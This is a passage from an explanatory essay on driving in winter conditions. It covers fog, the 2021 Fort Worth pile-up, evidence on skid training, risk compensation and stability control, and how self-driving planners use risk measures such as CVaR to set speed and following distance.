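Findings on fog conflict. Hjelkrem cites a study in which drivers slowed down and left significantly longer gaps. But *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012) starts from the observation that drivers in fog tend to follow closely. The researchers had 27 people drive a simulator in clear air and in fog to study how the gap affected steering and the feeling of risk. One plausible motive for following closely is to keep sight of the tail lights ahead, which show where the road goes. Fog also hides the passing scenery that helps drivers sense their speed, so they may be going faster than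 they realize.

### The Fort Worth pile-up

On 11 February 2021, about 130 vehicles crashed in the two southbound toll lanes of Interstate 35 West in Fort Worth, Texas. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY21FH005*, the lanes ran between concrete barriers and had a speed limit of 75 mph (121 km/h). The area had been below freezing for 36 hours. The private company that maintained the road had sprayed both lanes with brine on the morning of 9 February, 44 hours before the crash.

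Light freezing rain began at a nearby airport about four hours before the pile-up. At 3:08 a.m. a crash occurred on an icy part of the same interstate, five miles to the north. Crews went out to salt some sections, and at 3:40 the company lit signs warning drivers of icy conditions and urging caution. About 45 minutes before the pile-up, a crew drove north on the interstate looking for moisture. They saw none and put down no salt, according to NTSB's *Deficient Monitoring of Icy Roads, Speeding, Leads to I-35W Multi-Vehicle Crash* (2023). The elevated section where the pile-up occurred got no further treatment.

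Fifteen minutes before the deadly I-35W pileup, traffic on the icy highway averaged 65 mph (105 km/h) in the right lane and 82 mph (132 km/h) in the left. Speed in the left lane later topped 100 mph at one point. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Toll company failed to monitor, address icy highway before deadly I-35W pileup* took these figures from the company's report to the investigators. From 82 mph, a car needs more than 700 metres to stop on level ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1.

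At 6:04 a.m. a vehicle hit the right-hand barrier. Other vehicles then slid, spun and hit the barriers, and some stopped across the lanes. Nine minutes after the first impact, a large truck ran into the disabled vehicles. More drivers arrived and couldn't stop, and wreckage eventually blocked both lanes along about 335 metres of road. Six people died, two of them on foot after getting out of their vehicles, and ambulances took 36 others to hospital.

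The NTSB found that the company's monitoring was deficient and that speeds too fast for the conditions made the crash more severe. Slower drivers would have had more time to react and might have avoided the vehicles ahead. The company strongly disagreed with some of the conclusions and said that video showed precipitation starting at the site only minutes before the crash. If that is right, the crew checking for ice inspected this stretch before any had formed, and drivers had very little time to notice it. But the drivers had passed signs warning of ice, and the average driver in the left lane was still exceeding the dry-weather limit.

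### What drivers do well

Some people don't drive at all in bad weather. Sihvola found about 10% less traffic when road conditions were poor or hazardous, and 21% of the drivers interviewed had changed their travel plans or thought about it. Older drivers did this more often than others. People travelling for work seldom felt able to cancel or postpone their trips.

Drivers also adjust to weaknesses they know their cars have. Finncontact (1995) describes instrumented cars in Finland, some with studded winter tyres and some without. On slippery bends and approaches to junctions, drivers without studs went 2 to 4 km/h slower than drivers with them. In a line of traffic doing about 70 km/h, drivers without studs left 45 metres to the car ahead, while those with studs left 34. But on motorways in good conditions, drivers without studs went 5 to 6 km/h faster.

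Information about road conditions also helps drivers slow down. In Sihvola's study, police measured drivers' speeds, and when the forecast was poor, those who had heard about the road conditions drove 5 km/h slower than the rest. The information probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because worriers may be more likely to check the forecast. Still, the result suggests that drivers' speeds vary partly because of what they happen to know that day.

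A lower speed limit corrects only part of the shortfall. On the Finnish road with weather-controlled signs, cutting the limit from 100 to 80 km/h reduced the mean speed by only 3.4 km/h beyond the amount drivers had already slowed for the weather. The effect rose to 5.3 km/h when bad conditions were hard to see, and speeds became more uniform. Even these small reductions seem worthwhile. Finland also lowers many limits for the whole winter, and *Safety effects of lower speed limits during winter months* (Klang, 2018) credits this with preventing 36 injury crashes and 8 deaths each year.

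## Does greater driving skill prevent crashes?

Teaching people to handle a car better has mostly failed to reduce their crashes, and some skid courses seem to have increased them. Electronic stability control, which builds a similar skill into the car by braking individual wheels to counter a skid, has worked much better. It prevents many crashes without making anyone more careful. Both results bear on the premise that a safety margin depends more on choice than on handling.

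### Skill and style

Traffic psychologists distinguish between what a driver can do and what a driver chooses to do. Elander, West and French (1993), in *Behavioural correlates of individual differences in road traffic crash risk*, called these driving skill and driving style. Skill includes reacting quickly, judging speed and controlling the car. Style includes habits and preferences, such as how fast people drive, how closely they follow and how readily they overtake. Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, makes the same distinction but calls them "performance" and "behavior".

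The distinction matters because drivers set the difficulty of their own task. *Driver behavior* (1991), an earlier version of Evans's chapter, calls such a task "self-paced", a term from Näätänen and Summala (1976). A driver who gets better at handling snow can keep the same speed and have more spare capacity, or can drive faster and find it no harder than before. On packed snow, an expert who drives about 8 km/h faster than an ordinary driver loses the whole advantage in stopping distance.

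Comparing drivers of different ages gives a rough idea of how much driving style matters. In the United States in the 1980s, 40-year-olds had about a sixth as many severe crashes per kilometre as 20-year-olds, although the younger drivers had better eyesight and faster reactions. Researchers who photographed passing cars found that older drivers went more slowly and left longer gaps. Part of the difference in crashes is probably another kind of skill, because people learn to read traffic over 20 years, but Evans thinks it implausible that skill explains more than a small part.

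### Do racing drivers crash less?

In the early 1970s, many driving enthusiasts assumed that expert drivers were safe drivers. *Driver behavior* recounts that an editor of the American magazine *Road & Track* called the licensed racer "far safer than ordinary chaps". The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, was considering a Master Driver's License, which would have given privileges to people who could prove their skill.

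*On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) used state driving records to compare 447 racing drivers in Florida, New York and Texas with 1,053 other drivers of the same age and sex. The racing drivers all held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America. Over six to eight years, they had more crashes per person than the other drivers in all three states, and many more speeding offences.

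According to Heesch and Ng's (2017) literature review, *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, the difference in crashes was unlikely to be due to chance in Florida (p = 0.02) and New York (p = 0.001), but could easily have been due to chance in Texas. The racing drivers were about 35 on average, so youth doesn't explain the difference.

Mileage might explain some of the racing drivers' extra crashes. They said they drove more than the others, which would give them more chances to crash. Mileage didn't account for the extra crashes in a New York subgroup for which the researchers had mileage data, but they considered the data too limited to settle the matter. The researchers also identified the racing drivers from a 1971 list but counted crashes from as early as 1965, so some of the crashes may have happened before the drivers had learned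 to race.

The study also can't separate the effects of learning to race from the traits of people who want to learn. The training may have made these drivers bolder on public roads, or they may have been bold already and would have crashed even more without it. Evans finds the last possibility improbable, but the records can't rule it out.

A much larger survey, Heesch and Ng's *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions* (2017), found a smaller difference. It covered 3,050 Australians who took part in motor sport, nearly all as drivers. About 17% had had a collision while driving in the previous five years. The researchers compared the motor-sport participants with members of a motoring club and with an online panel who drove similar distances each year. Among people who drove less than 10,000 km a year, or at least 20,000 km,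 motor-sport participants were no more or less likely to have crashed than either group. Among those who drove at least 10,000 km but less than 20,000 km, they were more likely to have crashed than the online panel, but no more likely than the club members.

These answers are self-reported, a motor-sport safety institute helped pay for the work, and anyone who had died in a crash couldn't reply. But the study has a large sample and splits drivers by mileage, which Williams and O'Neill mostly couldn't do. The two studies give no sign that racing skill makes people safer on ordinary roads, and it is doubtful whether it makes them more dangerous.

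### What happened when countries taught skid control

Unlike racing, a compulsory course includes drivers who would not have chosen it. According to International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training*, every new driver in Norway had to take a course on slippery roads until the end of the 1980s, and in practice it taught skid recovery.

*Phase 2 in the driver education* (Glad, 1988) evaluated the Norwegian courses. The slippery-road course in the second phase of training increased crash risk for a couple of years, while a course on driving in the dark reduced it. Both effects appeared only among men. Similar courses in the first phase had no effect. The contrast between the two second-phase courses suggests that extra training isn't harmful in itself and that its content matters.

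Norway also tried a slippery-road course on drivers of heavy vehicles. Christensen and Glad (1996) compared drivers who had taken it with drivers who hadn't, compared each group's risk on slippery and dry roads, and fitted a statistical model of who crashed. Risk appeared higher after the course in all three analyses, but the increase was statistically significant only in the first. They couldn't tell whether the course had done harm, but concluded that it clearly hadn't reduced crashes.

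Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990, so researchers could compare the last drivers licensed under the old rules with the first licensed under the new ones. They sent questionnaires to 41,000 novices, and about three quarters replied. Drivers licensed under the new rules had as many crashes on slippery roads as those licensed under the old ones, although International Fleet World reports an increase in Finland. A smaller survey found that drivers who had taken the course were more confident of their skill on slippery roads and less afraid to drive on them.

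The Finnish comparison avoids the problem of keen drivers signing up for extra lessons, but it has other weaknesses. The two groups drove in different winters and reported their own crashes, and the survey covered only the period from 6 to 18 months after they got their licences.

A more serious problem is that a course may not teach the skill it is meant to test. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a summary by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, argues that skid courses are too short to make the necessary actions automatic, and that some of these actions go against instinct. Drivers still leave believing they have mastered them. If so, the Nordic results are good evidence about short courses but limited evidence about someone who has spent years driving on ice and really can correct a skid.

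### Why confidence can grow faster than skill

Most drivers think they drive well. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked groups of students in the United States and Sweden to rank their driving skill against that of the other people in the room, which avoided the usual vagueness about what "average" means. About 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skilful half. Since no more than half of a group can be in its top half, some students in both countries must have overrated their skill.

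Still, the result doesn't show that overconfident drivers crash more. Students may also have defined skill differently. One might count smooth gear changes and another never having had an accident, and each could be right by their own standard.

In a Swedish experiment, *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (1996), Nils Petter Gregersen taught two groups of learners emergency braking and avoidance. One group practised to become as skilled as possible, while the other practised in a way that showed them how limited and unpredictable their skill was. Afterwards the first group rated their own skill higher than the second did, but performed no better when tested. The experiment didn't follow the learners long enough to count crashes.

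Students can also learn a different lesson from the one their instructors intend. *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996) examined what students in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden thought their courses were for. They tended to rate manoeuvring as highly as anticipating danger. An instructor may use a skid pad to show students how easily they can lose control of a car, but the students could instead remember regaining control.

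### General driver education

The best evidence on training comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a course. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 such trials, with more than 300,000 drivers. In the 15 trials whose crash results could be pooled, drivers who received education had 0.98 times the crash risk of those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.01. At best, education prevented about 4% of crashes. In the four trials that counted injury crashes, the ratio was 1.12, but the interval was wide, from 0.88 to 1.41.

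The trials were of poor quality, and 23 of the 24 took place in the United States. They also provide little evidence about handling. Twenty tested remedial programmes for people with bad driving records, and the "education" ranged from a warning letter or a manual to group classes and individual sessions. Many of these programmes were designed to change how people chose to drive.

The review doesn't clearly support the idea that skill is useless and caution is everything, because lessons in caution didn't work either. It does support the argument for machines, which depends on human carelessness being hard to fix. If a cheap course could make people reliably careful in snow, there would be less reason to let software choose the speed.

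### Risk compensation and the Munich taxis

*Risk compensation* is the claim that people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, such as driving faster, following more closely or paying less attention. *Risk homeostasis theory* is the stronger claim that people adjust their behavior until they return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. If so, safety equipment brings no lasting reduction in crashes unless the level of risk people accept also falls.

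Anti-lock brakes (ABS) offered a good test because they did very well on test tracks. They stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial at a Munich taxi firm that randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without ABS. Of the 747 crashes recorded from 1981 to 1983, the cabs with ABS had slightly more than their share, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

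In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied how the drivers behaved and found that those with ABS cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The researchers identified six ways drivers could cancel the benefit of ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do in some conditions.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most studies of the subject, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit. With 747 crashes split about equally, the margin of error on the comparison is roughly 14% either way. The drivers all worked for one firm in one city, and because they earned their living by completing trips, they had more reason than commuters to drive faster when they had better brakes. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997) found that taxis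 with ABS in Norway followed other vehicles more closely, but it found no such effect from airbags. This fits the idea that drivers respond to equipment they can feel working, though this study also looked only at taxis.

Ordinary American drivers, by contrast, showed no significant difference in speed, headway, acceleration or overtaking with ABS. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent them instrumented cars for two months, one with ABS and one without. In an earlier experiment on a closed course, people drove faster if they had been told how ABS worked and had a chance to practise with it. Perhaps people compensate only when they know what the equipment does. In a telephone survey from the same research programme, many drivers didn't know what ABS did, or even whether their car had it.

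The crash records don't prove homeostasis either. One early analysis cited by Mazzae and colleagues found that ABS reduced fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads by 24% but came with 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. By 2000, an analysis of newer cars had found a benefit in most types of crash, including run-off-road crashes. If drivers had simply been restoring their preferred level of risk, the benefit shouldn't have grown as the equipment improved.

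Some of the disappointing results may have arisen even without drivers taking more risk, because a car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room to stop. In records from five American states, ABS reduced the risk of running into the car ahead on wet roads by about 32%, but increased the risk of being hit from behind by about 30%.

Drivers sometimes offset part of a safety improvement by driving faster, especially when they notice the improvement and gain something from the extra speed. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they always offset all of it.

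### Why stability control worked

Electronic stability control is the strongest evidence that handling matters. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is actually turning. When the two differ too much, it brakes one or more wheels and can cut engine power to bring the car back to the path the driver is steering. Skid courses try to teach roughly the same correction, but a driver can't brake a single wheel with an ordinary pedal.

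When American regulators decided in 2007 to require stability control on new cars, they estimated that it prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes in ordinary cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. The estimates came from comparing the crash records of the same models before and after they got the system, which limits the effect of differences between buyers of different models. The estimates also reflect any extra crashes by drivers who went faster because they had stability control.

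Anti-lock brakes and stability control may help even when another driver causes the crash. Matthes (2013) analysed a large set of German crash records and found that cars with either system suffered less damage in such crashes.

Stability control probably succeeded where skid training failed for several reasons. It acts within a fraction of a second, while a driver who took a course years ago has to recognise the skid, remember what to do and do it without panicking. Drivers also don't need to understand stability control, whereas ABS helps most if they keep pressing hard on the brake and steer sensibly. Finally, skid training leaves drivers feeling more capable on every later trip, but many people can own a car with stability control for years without knowing when it has helped them.

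These results count against a strong version of the premise that margin matters more than handling. Better control of the car would evidently have prevented many crashes at the speeds people were already driving. But stability control can't create grip, so a car that enters a snowy bend too fast for its tyres will still slide wide, even if the system keeps it pointing forwards.

Self-driving cars can also have stability control, but they will drive faster because of it only if engineers decide they should. Evans's evidence on professional drivers suggests why this control over speed matters.

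### When skill does help

Bus and tram drivers work to a timetable, so they have much less freedom to use their skill to drive faster. A Helsinki study that ran from 1947 to 1973 found that their crash rates were strongly correlated with their scores on a series of performance tests. *Driver behavior* describes two smaller cases. Bus drivers in Calgary who processed information better in laboratory tests had fewer crashes at work. A similar British study found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance. Evans concludes that skill improves safety when the difficulty of the task stays constant.

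A car whose software sets its speed by a fixed rule is in a similar position to the Helsinki tram. Better control should make it safer, because nobody on board can use that control to go faster. Norway's heavy-vehicle drivers show that driving professionally isn't enough by itself, though many of them presumably had more say over their speed than a tram driver does.

Winter driving experience helps less than one might expect. Finnish drivers encounter ice every year, but many fail to notice when the road is slippery. A driver who is excellent at correcting slides can still be going too fast when the first one of the day starts.

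Learning to anticipate hazards is a more promising kind of skill, because it affects the choice of speed. Heesch and Ng found limited evidence that training in spotting hazards and understanding one's own abilities promotes safer driving, whereas training in handling alone may do harm. Perhaps the most encouraging result is that Glad's course on driving in the dark reduced men's crashes, although we can't tell from his figures what the students learned. Long practice seems to help too. One review that Heesch and Ng cite found that 118 hours of supervised driving before the test, far more than any skid course provides, significantly reduced crash risk.

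The results for slippery roads are weaker. SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?* reports that skid-recovery courses can increase crashes and that skid-prevention courses don't appear to, but that people who take prevention courses seem less inclined to avoid slippery conditions. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tested a Norwegian anti-skid course tailored to four types of young driver, from "sensation seeker" to "safety seeker", and found no significant effect on crashes. But with only 169 students, the study had little chance of detecting one. If, hypothetically, one student in ten crashed during the follow-up, even a course that halved the risk for half the students would have prevented only about four crashes.

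Skilled drivers are not always cautious. In one questionnaire study, drivers who rated their car control highly tended to rate themselves lower on safe driving and to report more violations. Self-ratings are weak evidence of either skill or caution, and many drivers won't fit this pattern.

The claim that caution outweighs skill therefore holds best for drivers who choose their own speed and whose extra skill is in handling the car, probably above all young men who have just taken a skid course. It holds less well for drivers on a fixed timetable, and not at all for those who handle a car well and also slow down early every time. How many drivers do both is unknown, because none of these studies measured skill and caution in the same drivers on snow.

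## How does driving software turn risk into lower speed and longer gaps?

A self-driving car's planner sets speed and following distance by comparing possible ways of driving the next few seconds and picking the one with the best score. It repeats this calculation several times a second. Engineers can make the car more cautious by changing how the score treats unlikely but serious outcomes. They can also add limits that no plan may break, such as the minimum following distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

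### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is approaching a junction on a winter road, and another car is waiting to pull out. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The software predicts what the people nearby may do over the next few seconds. The waiting car might stay put, pull out slowly or pull out fast, so many systems produce several possible futures.
2. The planner generates candidate plans, each with a path and a speed at every moment. One might hold 50 km/h, another might ease off to 40, and another might brake to a stop.
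3. It simulates each candidate against the predicted futures and scores the results for collisions, near misses, progress, comfort and traffic rules.
4. The car carries out the first moment of the best plan, often a tenth of a second's worth, and starts again with fresh sensor data.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) builds on PDM-Closed, a planner that works much like this. PDM-Closed creates candidate plans by combining several target speeds with several sideways offsets from the lane centre. In its original form, it assumes that everyone else will keep their present velocity, so it tests each candidate against only one future.

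Other planners solve an optimisation problem instead of choosing from a list. They find the best sequence of steering and acceleration over a short horizon, apply the first step, and solve the problem again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. The controller in *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026), for example, plans four seconds ahead when merging, in steps of a tenth of a second.

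The cycle slows the car on ice without a special instruction, because a high speed gets a bad score when the car fails to stop in some of the simulated futures. This works only if the planner includes some futures in which the road is slippery, and it doesn't determine how much weight those futures should get.

### Five ways to score an uncertain outcome

Suppose a queue will come into view 40 metres ahead, and the planner has to decide whether to arrive at that point at 50 or 30 km/h. The road is icy with probability 1% and otherwise dry, and the car takes half a second to react. At 50 km/h it needs 21 metres to stop on dry asphalt but 105 on ice, where it would hit the queue at about 41 km/h. At 30 km/h it needs just under 40 metres on ice, so it stops in time on either surface. Let a crash cost 100 and the delay from driving at 30 km/h cost 2. (These costs are invented.)

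*Expected cost* is the average cost of all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a crash, and the planner picks the lowest-cost plan within that limit. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost that a plan will stay at or below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. The *worst case* is the highest cost of any outcome the model allows.

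In the table, C is the cost, P means probability and E means the average.

| Measure | Formula | 50 km/h | 30 km/h | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] = sum of probability × cost | 1 | 2 | 50 km/h |
| Chance constraint, 5% limit | P(crash) ≤ 0.05 | 1%, allowed | 0%, allowed | 50 km/h |
| VaR, 95% | smallest c with P(C ≤ c) ≥ 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 50 km/h |
| CVaR, worst 5% | minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/0.05 | 20 | 2 | 30 km/h |
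| Worst case | max C | 100 | 2 | 30 km/h |

At 50 km/h, one fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes are crashes with a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 20. Papers often define CVaR more simply, as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. That definition works for smooth distributions but fails here. The VaR is 0 and every outcome is at or above it, so the simpler definition would give 1, the same as the expected cost.

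VaR and the chance constraint both fail to account for how bad a crash is. If the penalty for a crash were 10,000 instead of 100, both would still select 50 km/h. A stricter ceiling of 0.5% on the probability of a crash would rule that speed out, but someone has to choose the ceiling.

Expected cost does take severity into account. Minimising it changes the choice to 30 km/h once the cost assigned to a crash exceeds 200 or the probability of ice exceeds 2%. Minimising CVaR selects 30 km/h in this example for any worst fraction smaller than half, so the choice of 5% makes no difference here. In closer cases it would matter a lot.

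Software that uses these scores can also reproduce the human habit of driving less cautiously when the car is safer. Suppose new tyres double the car's grip on ice. The fastest speed from which it can stop within 40 metres rises from 30 to about 42 km/h, and a planner that penalises delay will use most of that improvement to drive faster, much as the Munich taxi drivers cornered more sharply with anti-lock brakes. Engineers who want better tyres to increase the safety margin have to limit the speed with a separate rule.

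### From uncertainty to distance

The same measures can set a following distance. Wang and colleagues treat the future clearance between two vehicles as uncertain, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ (here μ is a distance and not the friction coefficient). If the clearance follows a bell curve, its average over the worst fraction α is

CVaR = μ − σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction α of outcomes below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. For the worst 5%, the multiplier on σ is about 2.06. The planner requires this tail average to stay above a minimum clearance.

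If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the car has to plan for an average clearance about 2.1 metres above the minimum, rising to 6.2 metres above it if the standard deviation is 3 metres. A VaR rule at the same level would use a multiplier of 1.64, so it would let the car follow a little more closely.

Uncertainty about grip also widens the range of possible clearances, especially at higher speeds, as in the earlier case of two cars with different grip. The planner can therefore meet its requirement by either dropping back or slowing down.

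### Three places to put the measure

In model predictive control, the risk measure usually enters as a constraint. The controller searches for the quickest and smoothest drive among those that keep the CVaR of getting too close within a limit.

A *safety filter* checks the main controller's commands without changing the controller itself. It replaces any command that looks unsafe with the nearest one that passes the check. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) tested filters of this kind with simulated pedestrians. The basic rule lowers the permitted approach speed as the car nears a pedestrian's safety zone. With the paper's settings, a car 10 metres outside a 3-metre zone may approach it at up to 10 metres per second, but a car 2 metres outside may approach at only 2 metres per second.

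That rule treats the measured positions as exact. Chang and colleagues designed another filter that allows for uncertainty. It draws ten possible positions for the car and ten for the pedestrian, checks all hundred pairs, and applies CVaR to the worst 5%. In their hardest test, the positions of three pedestrians were each uncertain by up to 5 metres in each direction. Across 300 runs, the CVaR filter kept the car at least 2.8 metres from every pedestrian in 98% of runs, compared with 67% for the basic filter.

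In successful runs, the CVaR filter's closest approach to the pedestrians averaged 11.3 metres, although the researchers considered 5.8 metres enough. The filter took 56 milliseconds per step, which is slightly too slow, because filters typically run 20 to 50 times a second and so have at most 50 milliseconds for each calculation.

Learned planners can use the same measures. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to generate ten possible futures for the surrounding traffic, then had an optimiser plan a path through them. They measured risk with CVaR over the worst 10% of futures, which with ten futures means the worst single one at each moment. They also considered a chance constraint, but it counts the futures in which the car gets too close, so its score jumps from one value to the next and is hard to train a network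 on. It also treats a near miss and a violent crash alike.

Meng and colleagues tested the planner on 100 recorded scenes from each of two public data sets, Waymo's and Argoverse 2. On Waymo's, it finished 96% of scenes without colliding or leaving its route, against 67% for the next best planner, and covered 80 metres on average, against 58. On Argoverse 2, it finished 92% and covered 26 metres, while a rival that planned around a single prediction did slightly better, with 93% and 31 metres. The other vehicles followed their recorded tracks in every test, so they couldn't react to the car. The team also didn't test the planner without its risk term, so better predictions, rather than that term, may explain much of the gain.

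*RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) changes only how an existing learned planner chooses among its candidate paths. It predicts four futures for each of 64 paths, then ranks the paths by their average result, their average over the worst fifth of results, and how much the results vary between futures. The score on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rewards both safety and progress, rose from 93.1 to 94.2, and on a harder version from 48.3 to 51.3. The same generator produced the candidates in both cases, so this is better evidence that selection matters, though some of the gain could come just from predicting futures.

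### Is risk aversion needed if the costs are right?

A defender of expected cost can say that the icy example undervalues a crash. Over 10,000 such approaches, driving at 50 km/h causes about 100 crashes, which cost 10,000 in total, while driving at 30 km/h costs 20,000 in delay. Anyone who finds the faster policy unacceptable presumably thinks that a crash is worse than 100 of these delays. If the model assigns a crash that higher cost, the lower speed has the lower expected cost, and no extra aversion to risk is needed. A company with thousands of cars will also see results close to the average, so it has little reason to fear bad luck on a single trip.

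This seems right, but only if the probabilities are right. If the true probability of ice is 3% rather than 1%, the expected cost of driving at 50 km/h is 3, and the planner has chosen the wrong speed even by its own standard. Such errors are most likely with rare hazards, because the software has few examples to learn from.

CVaR gives some protection against probabilities that the model underestimates. CVaR over the worst 5% equals the highest expected cost if the true probability of each outcome were up to 20 times the model's figure. In the example, that would raise the probability of ice from 1% to 20%, and 20% of 100 is again 20. But a hazard missing from the model has a probability of zero, and 20 times zero is still zero, so CVaR gives no protection against it.

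Zhao and Soatto kept the plain average but tried to correct the probabilities. They argued that prediction models underestimate rare, dangerous behaviour such as jaywalking, and that risk measures overcorrect by giving ordinary behaviour little or no weight. Their planner averages the penalty for each candidate plan over ten predictions. Two come from a model of normal behaviour, and the other eight come from the same model after the researchers have biased it towards collisions with that plan.

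They compared it with several other versions of PDM-Closed in simulations of jaywalkers and of drivers running red lights. The score runs from 0 to 100 and drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Otherwise it combines progress, comfort, time to collision and obedience to traffic rules. The "single pedestrian" columns show results with one jaywalker and no other traffic.

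| Planner | Single pedestrian, running | Single pedestrian, walking slowly | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, normal predictions | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| CVaR, worst half | 68.3 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| Expected cost, mixed predictions | 74.2 | 100.0 | 86.6 |

The worst-case planner did best with the running pedestrian and very badly with the slow one. The car can safely pass before a slow pedestrian reaches its lane, but if it slows down, the pedestrian steps in front of it when it is too close to stop.

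The mixed predictions got the best overall score, but this is weaker evidence against risk aversion than it looks, because the mixed planner differed from the CVaR planner in both its predictions and its measure. When CVaR and ordinary expected cost both used the normal predictions, CVaR scored higher, by 83.5 to 79.5. The mixed planner's 80% weight on dangerous behaviour is also a level of caution that the researchers had to tune, not an estimate of how often people run into the road. With one jaywalker, giving dangerous behaviour all the weight cut the score from 87.1 to 62.1.

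The choice of planner also matters less in ordinary driving. The rival planners all scored between 91 and 92 on the standard benchmark, so Zhao and Soatto built harder scenarios.

Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is sensor noise, which makes measurements vary by an amount that a good model can estimate. The second arises when the model has learned too little about what the sensors detect, so its estimate of the noise may be wrong. CVaR alone accounts only for the first. To handle the second, they used *distributionally robust* planning, in which the planner takes a set of probability distributions and plans for the one with the highest CVaR.

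In the CARLA driving simulator, a car had to pass a stationary obstacle to reach its destination. Its perception software had learned to locate cars. The obstacle was a car in the familiar condition and a motorcycle in the unfamiliar one, where the researchers also mounted the lidar at a different height than in training. Each method had 100 runs in each condition, and the methods with CVaR used the worst 10%.

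| Method | Familiar: arrived | Familiar: collided | Unfamiliar: arrived | Unfamiliar: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| CVaR, fixed set of distributions | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| CVaR, set that grows with the model's uncertainty | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

The single estimate worked perfectly with the car but not at all with the motorcycle, so results from the familiar condition did not reveal the problem. CVaR prevented most of the crashes, and guarding against errors in the model prevented nearly all of them. But with the fixed set, this protection often kept the self-driving car from arriving, even in the easy condition.

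These results support risk aversion mainly as protection against wrong probabilities, since a planner with correct costs and probabilities could use a plain average. On a winter road, a planner will rarely have a well-tested probability of ice, so giving bad outcomes some extra weight seems sensible, whether engineers do this in the risk measure or in the predictions.

### When no move is acceptable

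When a planner must obey a hard limit, every available plan may break it. Suppose the car in the icy example is already travelling at 50 km/h when it detects the ice. It needs 105 metres to stop and has 40. If the car must never touch the queue and has no room to steer round it, the optimisation problem has no solution, and the software returns an error when the car urgently needs a command.

Too much caution can cause this without any emergency. A planner that must be safe in every imaginable future will never pull out into traffic, because an approaching driver could always accelerate. Roboticists call this the *frozen robot problem*. In Ham and Ahn's easy condition, the method with the fixed set of distributions reached its destination in only 29 of 100 runs, partly because the solver could not find a plan that met the constraint.

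*DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how a small disturbance can trigger the failure. The researchers simulated a 1:43 scale car on a racetrack with obstacles. A controller with hard limits found efficient paths that missed the obstacles by only 2 or 3 millimetres on average, or about 10 centimetres at full size. They then added random errors of up to 5 millimetres to the car's position. Once an error put the car inside a forbidden zone, the controller had no solution, and the car crashed in all 40 trials.

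The car can still end up inside a wider border around an obstacle, so widening the border doesn't remove the problem. Fang and colleagues replaced the hard limits on obstacles with chance constraints, which allow a small probability of violation. Their controller measures how far the car has recently strayed from its predicted path and guards against a range of possible error distributions around those measurements. It left 15 to 35 millimetres, depending on the settings, and in the example shown, it got past the obstacles with random errors added. If the latest measurement leaves no solution, the controller plans from the position it predicted one step earlier. This keeps the calculation going but doesn't move the real car to safety.

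Another common remedy is to let the planner break the limit, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, so that it chooses the least bad plan available. The car on the ice would then brake as hard as its tyres allow and hit the queue at about 41 km/h. Chang and colleagues use such a penalty in their basic filter and warn that switching controllers cannot guarantee recovery once no possible command can bring the car back to safety.

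### Relaxing caution as uncertainty falls

A fixed clearance has to be wide enough for the most confusing situation, so it delays the car needlessly in clear ones. Wang and colleagues made the clearance depend on how much the car has learned about another driver. Their planner estimates a hidden trait, roughly how aggressive the driver is, and tracks the variance of that estimate. The required clearance is a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to the variance, so it shrinks when observation reduces the variance.

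The planner also gets a reward for reducing the uncertainty. At an intersection without signals, it may creep forward to see whether the other car yields. As the estimate improves, the reward shrinks and the planner proceeds to cross. The Finnish drivers who braked gently on an empty stretch to test the surface did something similar, although Wang and colleagues applied the idea only to uncertainty about other drivers.

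The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The tests simulated one other vehicle at a merge or an intersection, and varied the other driver's aggressiveness, the initial uncertainty about that aggressiveness, and the quality of the sensor data.

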